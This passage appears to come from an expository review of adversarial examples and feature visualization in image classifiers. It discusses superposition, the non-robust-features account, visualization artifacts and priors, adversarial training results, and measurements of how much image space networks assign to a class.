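Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features have to share the same space. In the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, Elimadi made 30 features strong (scale 6) and 70 weak (scale 0.2), and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

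The design made this outcome likely. With one feature in ten active, the attack budget was about 0.9, several times the full strength of a weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also barely increases the loss, which is squared error, so a feature with a thirtieth of the strength contributes about 1/900 as much. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently removed more features than ordinary training. The toy network only reconstructs its input, so there are no class labels for a feature to predict. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that image classifiers lose their non-robust features in this way.

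The mislabeling experiment with $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ is the hardest result for superposition to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from the mislabeled pictures because attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this. Suppose the first network's "cat" direction overlaps with its directions for wheels and windows, and the attack adds traces of both. A new network trained on these pictures would learn to associate wheels and windows with "cat", which would not help it recognize real cats. So interference from unrelated features should produce the failure to learn that Nakkiran found.

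An attack on overlapping features can include cues that predict the class. In the example with 100 overlapping features, half of the squared size of the best L2 attack comes from raising the target feature itself. But faint traces of visible features can't explain learning from $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$, so the target would have to be a non-robust feature.

Overlaps might also follow real similarities between classes. Stevinson and colleagues found that separately trained image classifiers arranged their classes in similar ways, such as placing "cat" near "dog". The features that overlap with "cat" might then be ones that cats share with other animals, and a new network could learn something from them. In toy networks, however, features that often occur together tend to become perpendicular, so "cat" would overlap mostly with features that do not appear alongside cats.

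Superposition is better understood as an explanation of how a network stores its cues than as a competing explanation of where they come from. It can explain how thousands of weak cues fit into a few hundred dimensions and why slightly changing many of them changes a logit so much. But it can explain the $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ result only if at least some of those cues also predict the label in the data.

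The two accounts differ about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility by the data and the allowed perturbations, without reference to any network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a direction perpendicular to those of other features, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them. If they are right, a wider network could become more robust without giving up as many features. That would fit Bereska and colleagues' finding that wide networks often gained effective features under adversarial training.

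## What the optimization itself contributes

Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence comes from small changes to real photographs. Applying their explanation to a picture built from noise also requires assuming that the search raises the score through the same cues that help classify photographs, and that an extreme amount of a cue means the same thing as a normal amount. Their experiment with pictures that started as noise supports the first assumption. But they optimized each picture to match a network's response to a real photograph, which kept the response near its normal range, while a search for the highest possible logit has no such target.

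### A real cue far outside its natural range

In the 10,000-pixel example, a classifier can use the average of all the pixels as its score for the class $+1$. Natural pictures of that class score about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The gradient is 1/10,000 for every pixel, whatever the picture looks like, so gradient ascent from a blank picture brightens all the pixels equally and never stops if nothing limits their values. When every pixel reaches 50, the score is also 50, nearly 5,000 standard deviations above the natural average.

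The average predicts the class, so the search has found a real cue, but no data show what a score of 50 means. Suppose a second classifier uses the same average but counts anything above 0.2 as 0.2, and a third classifier's score falls as the average rises above 0.2. The search would reach 50 only with the first classifier. No realistic training set would distinguish the three, because a natural picture would have to lie 15 standard deviations from its class average to reveal the difference.

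Knowing the exact distribution doesn't make the maximizing input a good example of its class either. For this distribution, the log-odds in favor of $+1$ are 1,000 times the average, which makes them about 50 for a typical natural picture and 50,000 for the maximizing input. The classifier correctly picks $+1$ as the more likely of the two classes, but the input's log probability density under $+1$ is about 12.5 million lower than a typical picture's. If a faulty camera produced such a picture once in a billion times, the fault would explain it far better than either class would.

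Nguyen and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2014 for their unrecognizable images. A classifier estimates the probability of each label given the picture, $p(y\mid x)$, but not the probability of the picture itself, $p(x)$. They suggested that a model that also estimated $p(x)$ could lower its confidence on implausible pictures, but no such model at the time could handle ImageNet.

To supply the missing data, they also added 9,000 unrecognizable images to the ImageNet training set as a 1,001st class, trained a new network, and evolved new images against it. The network's median confidence in the evolved images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% for the original network. The retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable images drawn by the same kind of program to the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the program's style. With handwritten digits, the search still found new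 high-confidence images after 15 rounds of retraining.

Extrapolation may not fully explain these images. Many repeat one element, such as a remote control's buttons, many times. Removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than an object's overall structure, which favors the wrong-concept reading.

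### Gradients, steps and starting points

The checkerboard patterns in the gradient arise because a convolution, which slides a small filter across the picture, can cover some pixels more often than others. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, so a filter three pixels wide covers every other pixel in a row twice and the pixels between them once. The gradient adds up the contributions from all the filter's positions, so in two dimensions a pixel receives one, two or four of them, in a regular grid. Unless the filter's weights compensate, gradient ascent adds this grid to the picture. Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because it passes on only the largest of several neighboring values and sends the whole gradient back to that one.

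*Feature Visualization* treats these operations as an important cause of the noise but not a full explanation. Later results suggest that depth matters too. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that pictures optimized for a vision transformer contained much more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this with older networks such as VGG, although VGG also uses pooling. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies an image generator, reports clear pictures for early layers even without its full set of constraints, and attributes their clarity to the gradient's short path.

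The norm used to define the steepest step also affects the result. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is $(4, 1, -1)$. The steepest step under the L2 norm changes the pixels in those proportions, while the steepest step under the L-infinity norm changes each pixel by the same amount, $(1, 1, -1)$, however small its gradient. *Feature Visualization* shows that L-infinity steps increase fine patterns, although both kinds of step raise the same logit.

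A logit usually has many local maxima, and the starting point helps determine which one the search reaches. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, even runs with identical random seeds diverged because of tiny numerical differences. All the stimuli for the face area looked like faces, but the clearest face was not the one with the highest predicted response. The paper therefore recommends inspecting several runs to choose a representative stimulus.

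*High-Low Frequency Detectors* defends visualizations by arguing that every pixel that differs from the initial noise changed because the change made the neuron respond more strongly. This makes the link causal, whereas the photographs that activate a neuron most may contain things that merely accompany the cause. The argument is sound for simple pixel-by-pixel ascent, but it establishes a cause only for the images the search passes through. In the 10,000-pixel example, brightness causes the score of 50, but we still don't know how to interpret that score.

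### Pixels or Fourier coefficients

A search need not adjust pixels directly. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from one broad wave across the whole frame to ripples a few pixels wide, and the search can adjust the strength of each wave instead. If the picture is $x=Az$, where $z$ lists the new variables and the matrix $A$ turns them into pixels, a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $z$ changes the picture by

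$$\Delta x=\eta\,AA^{\top}\nabla_x S_c(x)$$

When the variables are pixels, $AA^{\top}$ is the identity matrix and has no effect. *Feature Visualization* instead scales each wave's amplitude by one over its frequency, which roughly matches natural images. Because this scaling appears in both $A$ and $A^{\top}$, a wave with 100 cycles across the picture changes 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, given the same gradient.

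Searching over Fourier variables can still reach every picture and leaves each picture's logit unchanged. It changes only the path of the search, but this can affect the result because searches stop after a limited number of steps and can settle on different local maxima. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier variables mainly speed up the search or steer it toward other maxima. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes both effects and adds that some choices of variables make some pictures unreachable.

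Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images show how much the choice of image encoding can matter. Mutating pixels gave a median confidence of 21.59% across the ImageNet classes, while mutating a program that draws regular patterns gave 88.11% in a quarter as many rounds. When people chose which images to keep, the same kind of program drew objects that both they and an ImageNet network could recognize, so the program's limits do not explain why Nguyen and colleagues' images were unrecognizable.

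Fel and colleagues restrict the Fourier variables further. They fix the strength of every wave at its average $r$ over natural photographs and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the crests fall:

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. In the 10,000-pixel example, the average brightness is the Fourier coefficient at frequency zero. The constraint fixes its size at about 0.05, so the search can choose only its sign. The result scores 0.05 and stays within the natural range, but the three classifiers that differ above 0.2 would all produce the same picture, which therefore gives no evidence of how each one extrapolates.

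### Penalties and random transformations

The more common remedy is to maximize $S_c(x)-\lambda R(x)$, where the penalty $R$ might be the squared length that Simonyan and colleagues used or a measure of the differences between neighboring pixels. With the squared length, each pixel in the 10,000-pixel example ends at $1/(20{,}000\,\lambda)$, so the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ determines the result. The score is 50 when $\lambda=0.000001$ and 0.05 when $\lambda=0.001$.

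Even the second picture is unlike a natural one. Every pixel equals 0.05, so the picture is uniform and has an L2 length of 5, while natural pictures have noisy pixels and a length of about 100. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this a typical-set mismatch, meaning that in many dimensions the single best point can be very different from the points that usually occur. It also shows that the penalized search finds the peak of a distribution proportional to $\exp(S_c(x)-\lambda R(x))$. The penalty therefore acts as a prior, an assumption about which pictures are plausible before the network's score is considered. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels favors smooth pictures, so it suppresses real edges as well as noise.

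Random transformations change the objective in another way:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a small random shift, rotation, crop or change of scale. Suppose a network's score rises with a pattern of alternating bright and dark columns, each one pixel wide. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel reverses the pattern and its effect on the score. If half the transformations include such a shift, the effects cancel, and the search gains nothing by adding the pattern. Broad shapes hardly change under the same shift and survive. With transformations of this kind, *Probing the Probes* obtained pictures for concepts such as "car" and "horse" that agreed with the patterns in natural examples.

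Fel and colleagues measured the drawbacks of these constraints. They optimized images for the class logits of a vision transformer without the random transformations, and measured how far the images were from natural photographs of the class in the network's internal layers.

| Constraints on the search | Logit reached | Distance from natural photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wave strengths, random crops and noise | 5.05 | 617.9 |
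| Fixed wave strengths, random noise | 8.18 | 680.1 |
| Fixed wave strengths only | 11.7 | 707.3 |
| Fourier variables with random transformations | 3.22 | 673.3 |
| Fourier variables only | 12.4 | 735.9 |

Constraints that led the search to natural pictures lowered the logit by more than half. The network therefore gives higher scores to the less natural pictures, although its training may never have tested those scores. These results count against a strong version of the artifact reading, in which the search produced noise only because it got stuck before reaching a more natural and higher-scoring picture. On that reading, the constraints should have raised the logit.

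The natural-looking pictures, made with fixed wave strengths, also transferred better. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to between 48% and 97% of them, compared with between 20% and 64% of the pictures made with the ordinary Fourier method. More of what the ordinary method adds may therefore be specific to one network. But even 20% is far above chance, so the ordinary method's pictures also contain cues that several networks share.

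### What a learned prior can hide

The strongest constraint is a model of natural images. One method trains a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture, then searches only over $z$:

$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\max_z\ S_c(G(z))$$

The pictures look realistic because the generator makes everything it draws look realistic. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could mislead. Suppose all the cows in a training set stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization might show convincing cows on grass, and an observer would conclude that the unit detects cows. A less natural picture of only grass would have revealed the mistake.

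*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes drawing many samples instead of finding one maximum. The samples come from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,\exp(\beta\,s(x))$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $s$ is the activation of the unit under study, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favor high activations. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the 10,000-pixel example, $\beta=100$ makes all but about one sample in 22,000 come from class $+1$. Their average score is 0.06, and their pixels are as noisy as those of natural pictures.

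For real networks, the researchers used a diffusion model in place of $p$ and tested 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision network. They adjusted each method to reach similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for Fel and colleagues' method. A clear meaning may still be wrong, and the researchers accept that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

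Another of their experiments shows how much a prior can change the pictures. They kept one feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7 while increasing the influence of a text prompt, and the content of the pictures changed considerably. Very different pictures can therefore activate the same feature about equally, and which of them the researcher sees depends on something other than the feature.

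### Visualizations unrelated to normal processing

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a maximizing input can be entirely unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Part of the circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a picture from a visualization search, which is easy because search pictures look artificial at every step. The circuit passes on the original unit's signal, for feathers say, when the input is a photograph, and a different signal, such as one for donuts, when it is a search picture. The search then produces a picture of a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. The researchers could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they altered all the visualizations in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

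Their other method, which needs no detector, adds units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for natural pictures and switch on only when activations exceed the natural range. These units made all 512 visualizations in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. As in the 10,000-pixel example, but now in a real network, behavior on photographs does not limit behavior at higher activations.

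Nobody deliberately builds such circuits in ordinary training, so the researchers also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. They visualized ten classes with the standard method, which includes Fourier variables and random transformations, and compared the activations with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Even unfamiliar photographs, of objects outside the ImageNet classes, resembled others of their kind much more closely than this in all but the last few layers.

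A picture optimized for "cat" thus seems to raise the "cat" logit largely through different internal processing than a photograph of a cat does. This is some evidence against the alien-concept reading, which implies that the two share cues. It does not refute that reading, because the comparison ranks all the activations in a layer, up to 802,816 of them, and a few shared cues would hardly affect the result.

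The researchers also proved that someone who knows where a function reaches its highest and lowest values can generally infer little about its values elsewhere. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pixels between 0 and 1, the functions $f(x)=x_1$ and $g(x)=1-x_2$ both reach their maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$, but at $(1,1)$ $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0. The theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues cite, people who saw visualizations predicted better than chance which of two photographs would activate a unit more. In Fel and colleagues' study of 174 people, the standard Fourier method did not help significantly more than showing no visualization, though the pictures from their own method did help.

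The highest activation a feature can reach is also a poor guide to when a model uses it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* tracked features across an image generator's denoising steps. For one feature, the strongest visualization came from a step at which the feature was less often among the most active.

### Natural-looking pictures from an unmodified network

The volcanoes and street scenes that Fort and Whitaker obtained from CLIP are the most striking evidence for the artifact reading, because they came from networks that nobody had retrained or connected to an image generator. The method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, combines the layers of the picture as

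$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\operatorname{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

where $P_r$ is the layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid range. The score to be raised is the similarity between CLIP's internal summaries of the picture and of a text.

A simplified version with a 100-by-100 image and only two layers shows why this suppresses noise. One layer has a single value for the whole image, and the other has a value for each of the 10,000 pixels. Raising the single value brightens every pixel, so its gradient is the sum of all the pixel gradients. If each of those is 1/10,000, the sum is 1, and the coarse layer changes 10,000 times as fast as any pixel in the fine layer. If the pixel gradients alternate between $+1/10{,}000$ and $-1/10{,}000$, they cancel in the coarse layer, and the pattern can grow only through the slow fine layer. Broad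 shapes therefore grow much faster than fine patterns, which had little time to develop because Fort and Whitaker ran the search for only 100 steps.

The layers are thus a prior, as Fort and Whitaker say. In their pictures, as in natural images, power falls as the inverse square of the spatial frequency, but a method that favors coarse structure so heavily should produce something similar. They also found that adding random shifts and noise was crucial. But the layers, shifts and noise contain no information about volcanoes, so the plume, the slopes and their arrangement must come from CLIP. This is good evidence that a network whose maximizing inputs look like static can still represent what its categories look like.

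The result is weaker evidence that the static is only an artifact, because the full-resolution layer can still represent the noise and CLIP still scores it highly. Fort and Whitaker explain the result by saying that natural pictures and noise-like ones have the same internal summary, and they cite Ilyas and colleagues for the view that both are truly predictive of it. On their account, the method produces one kind of solution, but the other kind still exists.

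The researchers also steered the search in ways that affect what we can infer from the results. They added prompts that favored realistic rendering and penalized the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because the search might otherwise write the requested content in the picture as text. Written words are a useful cue for a network trained to match pictures with captions, so the word "volcano" can raise the score of a picture that shows no volcano. Suppressing text improves the picture but hides a way CLIP's score differs from the concept. Some CLIP models also produced particularly poor pictures for no obvious reason, so success with a few models does not show that every network with noisy maximizing inputs has an equally good underlying representation.

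## What changes when networks are trained to resist small perturbations

Fort and Whitaker obtained recognizable pictures by changing the search while keeping the network the same. Adversarial training allows the opposite comparison, changing the network while still searching with plain gradient ascent. If gradient ascent on a robust network still produced static, that would be evidence that the search is more responsible for it.

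### How worst-case training removes a fragile cue

Adversarial training attacks each training picture and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked picture. The attack pushes the fragile cues toward a wrong class, so a network that relies on them has a high loss, and the adjustment makes it rely on them less. The next attack exploits whatever fragile cues the network still relies on.

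For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and an L-infinity budget, the worst-case evidence for the right label is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can reduce the evidence for the correct label by $\varepsilon$ per unit of weight, so a cue is worth using only if it agrees with the label by more than $\varepsilon$ on average. In the 10,000-pixel example from Tsipras and colleagues, each pixel agrees with the label by 0.05. With a budget of 0.1, each unit of weight on a pixel lowers the evidence by 0.05 on average, and adding more pixels lowers it further. The stripe agrees by 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after the attack, so training drops the pixels and keeps the stripe. With a budget of 0.04, each pixel would still contribute 0.01, and the average of all 10,000 would be right 84% of the time under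 attack, so the classifier would keep using them.

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) use a version in which the stripe predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and each of $d$ pixels has a mean of $10/\sqrt d$ times the label. The expected average of the pixels is ten standard deviations from zero for any $d$, so the average predicts the label almost perfectly. Reversing this cue takes a shift of $20/\sqrt d$ per pixel, which is 0.2 for 10,000 pixels but only 0.02 for a million. Spreading the cue over more pixels therefore makes it easier to reverse but no less accurate. A classifier that can't use the average has to rely on the stripe, so its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 90%.

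### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on real photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one they had adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 76.13% to 57.90%, while accuracy under attack rose from 0.13% to 35.16%. On the nine broad classes of restricted ImageNet, accuracy on unmodified images fell only from 98.01% to 92.39%, perhaps because visible cues are nearly enough to distinguish broad classes such as dogs and birds, but not similar breeds of terrier.

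Papers on robust networks rarely report what an ordinary network of the same design would score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust network in each category and the average gap in ordinary accuracy between all the robust networks and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design.

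| Pictures and budget | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, under attack | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −7.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −17.5 |

For about half of the networks, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact one. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, so the ImageNet gap is the most reliable. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

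These figures are still close to the state of the art. When Bunzel compiled the data in July 2026, the newest entry on the leaderboard was from 2024. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested four strong networks on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, under the same attacks and budget as in the table (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026). The most robust network scored 62.3%. After more than a decade of work, the best ImageNet networks still misclassify more than a third of photographs when the photographs are invisibly altered.

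The alien-concept reading predicts this drop in accuracy, because a network that stops using real cues should make more mistakes. But the drop is weak evidence for that reading, since almost any strong restriction on training can lower accuracy. The mislabeling experiments test more directly whether the fragile cues are real.

### Plain gradient ascent on a robust network

In 2019, the research group that proposed the feature account published two papers on what the maximizing inputs of robust networks look like. Engstrom and colleagues maximized individual outputs of the penultimate layer, starting from noise or random photographs. They took 200 gradient steps of L2 length 1, without a penalty, random transformations or Fourier variables. The only limit, an L2 distance of 1,000 from the starting image, had no effect because no two images of this size are that far apart.

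Maximizing an output of the ordinary ResNet-50 produced images that looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting picture. With the robust ResNet-50, the images showed recognizable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and maximizing the same output from different starting points produced the same pattern. The patterns also matched the test photographs that activated the output most, so they were not artifacts of the search.

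Engstrom and colleagues also changed photographs until the penultimate layer responded to each as it did to a different target photograph, a method Ilyas and colleagues had used to filter their datasets. An almost invisible change was enough for the ordinary network, but a close match in the robust network required a change far larger than the limit of 3 used in training, and the altered picture came to look like the target. This worked even for photographs of objects outside the training classes. Training on tiny perturbations had therefore changed the network's behavior far from the training photographs, where the training rule does not directly constrain it.

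Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, changed images to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class. They used this method to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and turn sketches into animals. They generated objects from all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a single classifier, although it labeled only 45% of photographs correctly.

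Some of the structure in the generated pictures came from their starting points. Santurkar and colleagues drew these from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so each picture began with plausible colors and a rough layout, and the search could move at most 40 L2 units away. But Engstrom and colleagues started their searches from noise, and Santurkar and colleagues also turned photographs of one class into another, so this objection does not apply to those results.

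The Inception Score, a measure of image quality, also gave a misleading result. It uses another classifier to check that generated pictures receive confident and varied labels. The robust classifier's ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. They did much worse than BigGAN on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The researchers attributed the high Inception Score to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to the classifier that computes the score.

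### Why the gradients look meaningful

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, try to explain why the gradients of robust networks resemble objects. Like Shamir and colleagues, they assume that natural pictures lie on a thin surface, or manifold. A small change to a natural picture can then be split into a part along the surface, which leads to another natural picture, and a part that leaves the surface. They call a network off-manifold robust if its output changes relatively little in response to the part that leaves the surface.

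For very small random noise $u$, this property is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. The output changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and averaging over the noise gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\approx\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

If the gradient has length 3 along the surface of natural pictures and 4 perpendicular to it, the off-surface part makes up 16/25, or 0.64, of the squared length, and most of a gradient step goes into changes that no natural picture would show. If training reduces the off-surface part to 1 and leaves the other at 3, that share falls to 0.1, and a step mostly turns one natural picture into another.

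Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, so the penalty alone does not explain why the off-surface part should shrink first. The proposed explanation is that a network has to respond to some changes along the surface to label its training pictures correctly, which counteracts the penalty. Nothing counteracts it off the surface, because there are no training pictures there.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-18s with three kinds of robust training at increasing strength. Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths, measured by their similarity to the changes an image generator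 would make to remove noise from a picture. Too much robust training can therefore make a network so insensitive that its gradients lose their meaning again.

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the best possible classifier would have such gradients. This seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian example, where the best classifier's gradient pointed mostly along a narrow direction, 79 degrees from the line joining the class centers. But the two papers define the data differently. Srinivas and colleagues consider pictures with noise added, because the best classifier is otherwise undefined off the surface. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 in both directions of the Gaussian example changes the best weights from 1 and 10 to about 0.91 each, and the angle falls to 39 degrees. The noise hides the narrow cue, so the best classifier relies on it much less. Choosing how much noise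 to add therefore means choosing which differences between pictures should count.

The researchers have not proved that robust training must produce this property, and their theorem covers only very small changes near natural pictures. The theorem explains why the first steps of a search from a natural picture look sensible, but it does not cover a search that begins with noise, because noise is far from natural pictures.

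### The judgment built into epsilon

The 2019 pictures rule out a strong version of the artifact reading, in which gradient ascent on a deep network always ends in static. The ordinary and robust ResNet-50s had the same layers, including those that make gradients uneven, and were searched the same way, but they had learned to use different cues. However, because the two networks have different weights, a recognizable picture from the robust one does not show what the ordinary one's static meant, or whether the ordinary one also represents the visible shape of a dog.

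Besides photographs and labels, adversarial training gives the network a rule that every picture within $\varepsilon$ of a training photograph has the same label as the photograph. People chose this rule because they do not notice such changes. Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a way of giving the network a "human prior". Results from robust networks therefore do not show that photographs and labels alone are enough to teach a network the human concept.

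In the 10,000-pixel example, this rule contradicts the data. An attacked $+1$ picture looks just like a natural picture of class $-1$ with the wrong stripe, but adversarial training labels it $+1$. A learner trained only on natural pictures and their labels would have no reason to give it that label.

A defender of the human-concept view can reply that the rule consists only of a norm and a number, neither of which describes a dog, so the muzzle and ears in a robust network's pictures must come from the training photographs. This seems right, and it suggests that the data do contain the visible concept, but that training for accuracy alone doesn't favor it over cues that people can't see.

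The rule also removes only cues that a small change can reverse, so misleading cues can remain if they are robust. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras under L-infinity attacks, then tried to use it to turn images of zebras into horses. The conversion failed, apparently because the classifier associated "horse" with blue sky, a background cue that the attacks were too small to reverse. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers agreed with people only about as often as chance on pictures optimized to make two such classifiers disagree. They explain that the training rule doesn't directly constrain how classifiers respond to changes larger than $\varepsilon$.

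### How much of picture space counts as "cat"

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole set of pictures that a network assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

where $D$ is the number of color values. To draw a sample, they started from uniform random noise and raised the class's log-probability by gradient ascent, stopping once the network was 90% confident. From many samples they then estimated how many dimensions the set has. Their main measure is the participation ratio, computed from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

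$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbors and gives a lower bound in high dimensions.

| Network and pictures | Color values | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
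| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The researchers call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They also offer it as an explanation of adversarial examples. If the "cat" set nearly fills the space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. In their simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random picture to a $d$-dimensional set includes the term $(D-d)/6$, which falls from about 510 to 2 as $d$ rises from 10 to 3,060. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that were farther from random pictures, as expected under this explanation.

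The agreement between the dimension estimates and the distances adds little support for the theory, because the two are nearly the same measurement. Every search begins with noise, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise. A million pictures of uniform noise, as many as the samples used for CIFAR-10, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 for the ordinary network therefore mostly shows that a very small change to any noise picture can make the network confident of any class.

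The fixed threshold also favors the robust networks. They are usually 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 photographs that they label correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. Requiring 90% excludes many pictures that a robust network would treat as typical cats, which may partly explain why its set is smaller. Nobody measured the set of pictures that people recognize as cats. Natural photographs stand in for it, although people also recognize drawings and badly damaged photographs.

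The samples also qualify the 2019 results. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced only noise-like pictures. A network with 71% accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, but its pictures for the other classes were mostly unrecognizable. Those three classes had the lowest participation ratios (80 to 140). These searches started from uniform noise, used small pictures and stopped at 90% confidence, while the 2019 searches used larger pictures and ran for a fixed number of steps. So whether a robust network's maximizing input looks like an object also depends on the search.

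Salvatore and colleagues regard the mismatch as a failure of the network's concept, which is the wrong-concept reading. They object that Ilyas and colleagues' account accepts hidden cues and so gives up on making machine vision match human vision. They also argue that ignoring certain features would not by itself shrink the whole set, and the 10,000-pixel example supports this. A classifier that uses only the stripe ignores all the pixels, so the pixels can take any value and the set keeps almost all its dimensions. Something else must change in robust networks, such as how much of the picture has to look right before the network is confident.

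Their CLIP experiment is harder to fit to the wrong-concept reading. CLIP does not have to choose from a fixed list of classes, and they required a picture-text similarity of 0.6, about twice what photographs usually reach. The set of matching images for "a photo of a bedroom" was still huge, so forced choice is not the only cause. But the set for a string of random letters was just as large. If the size of the set does not depend on whether the text means anything, it seems to reflect how CLIP behaves far from its training data more than a mistaken idea of bedrooms. A critic who thinks a concept of "bedroom" must exclude static will still count this as a failure.

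### Where attacks on accurate networks fall

In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues asked whether networks use more human-like cues as their accuracy improves. They attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, looking for the smallest L2 change that altered the network's label for each photograph. They then compared where these changes fell with maps of the parts that people had found useful for recognizing the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the more useful people found a part of the picture, the more the attack changed it.

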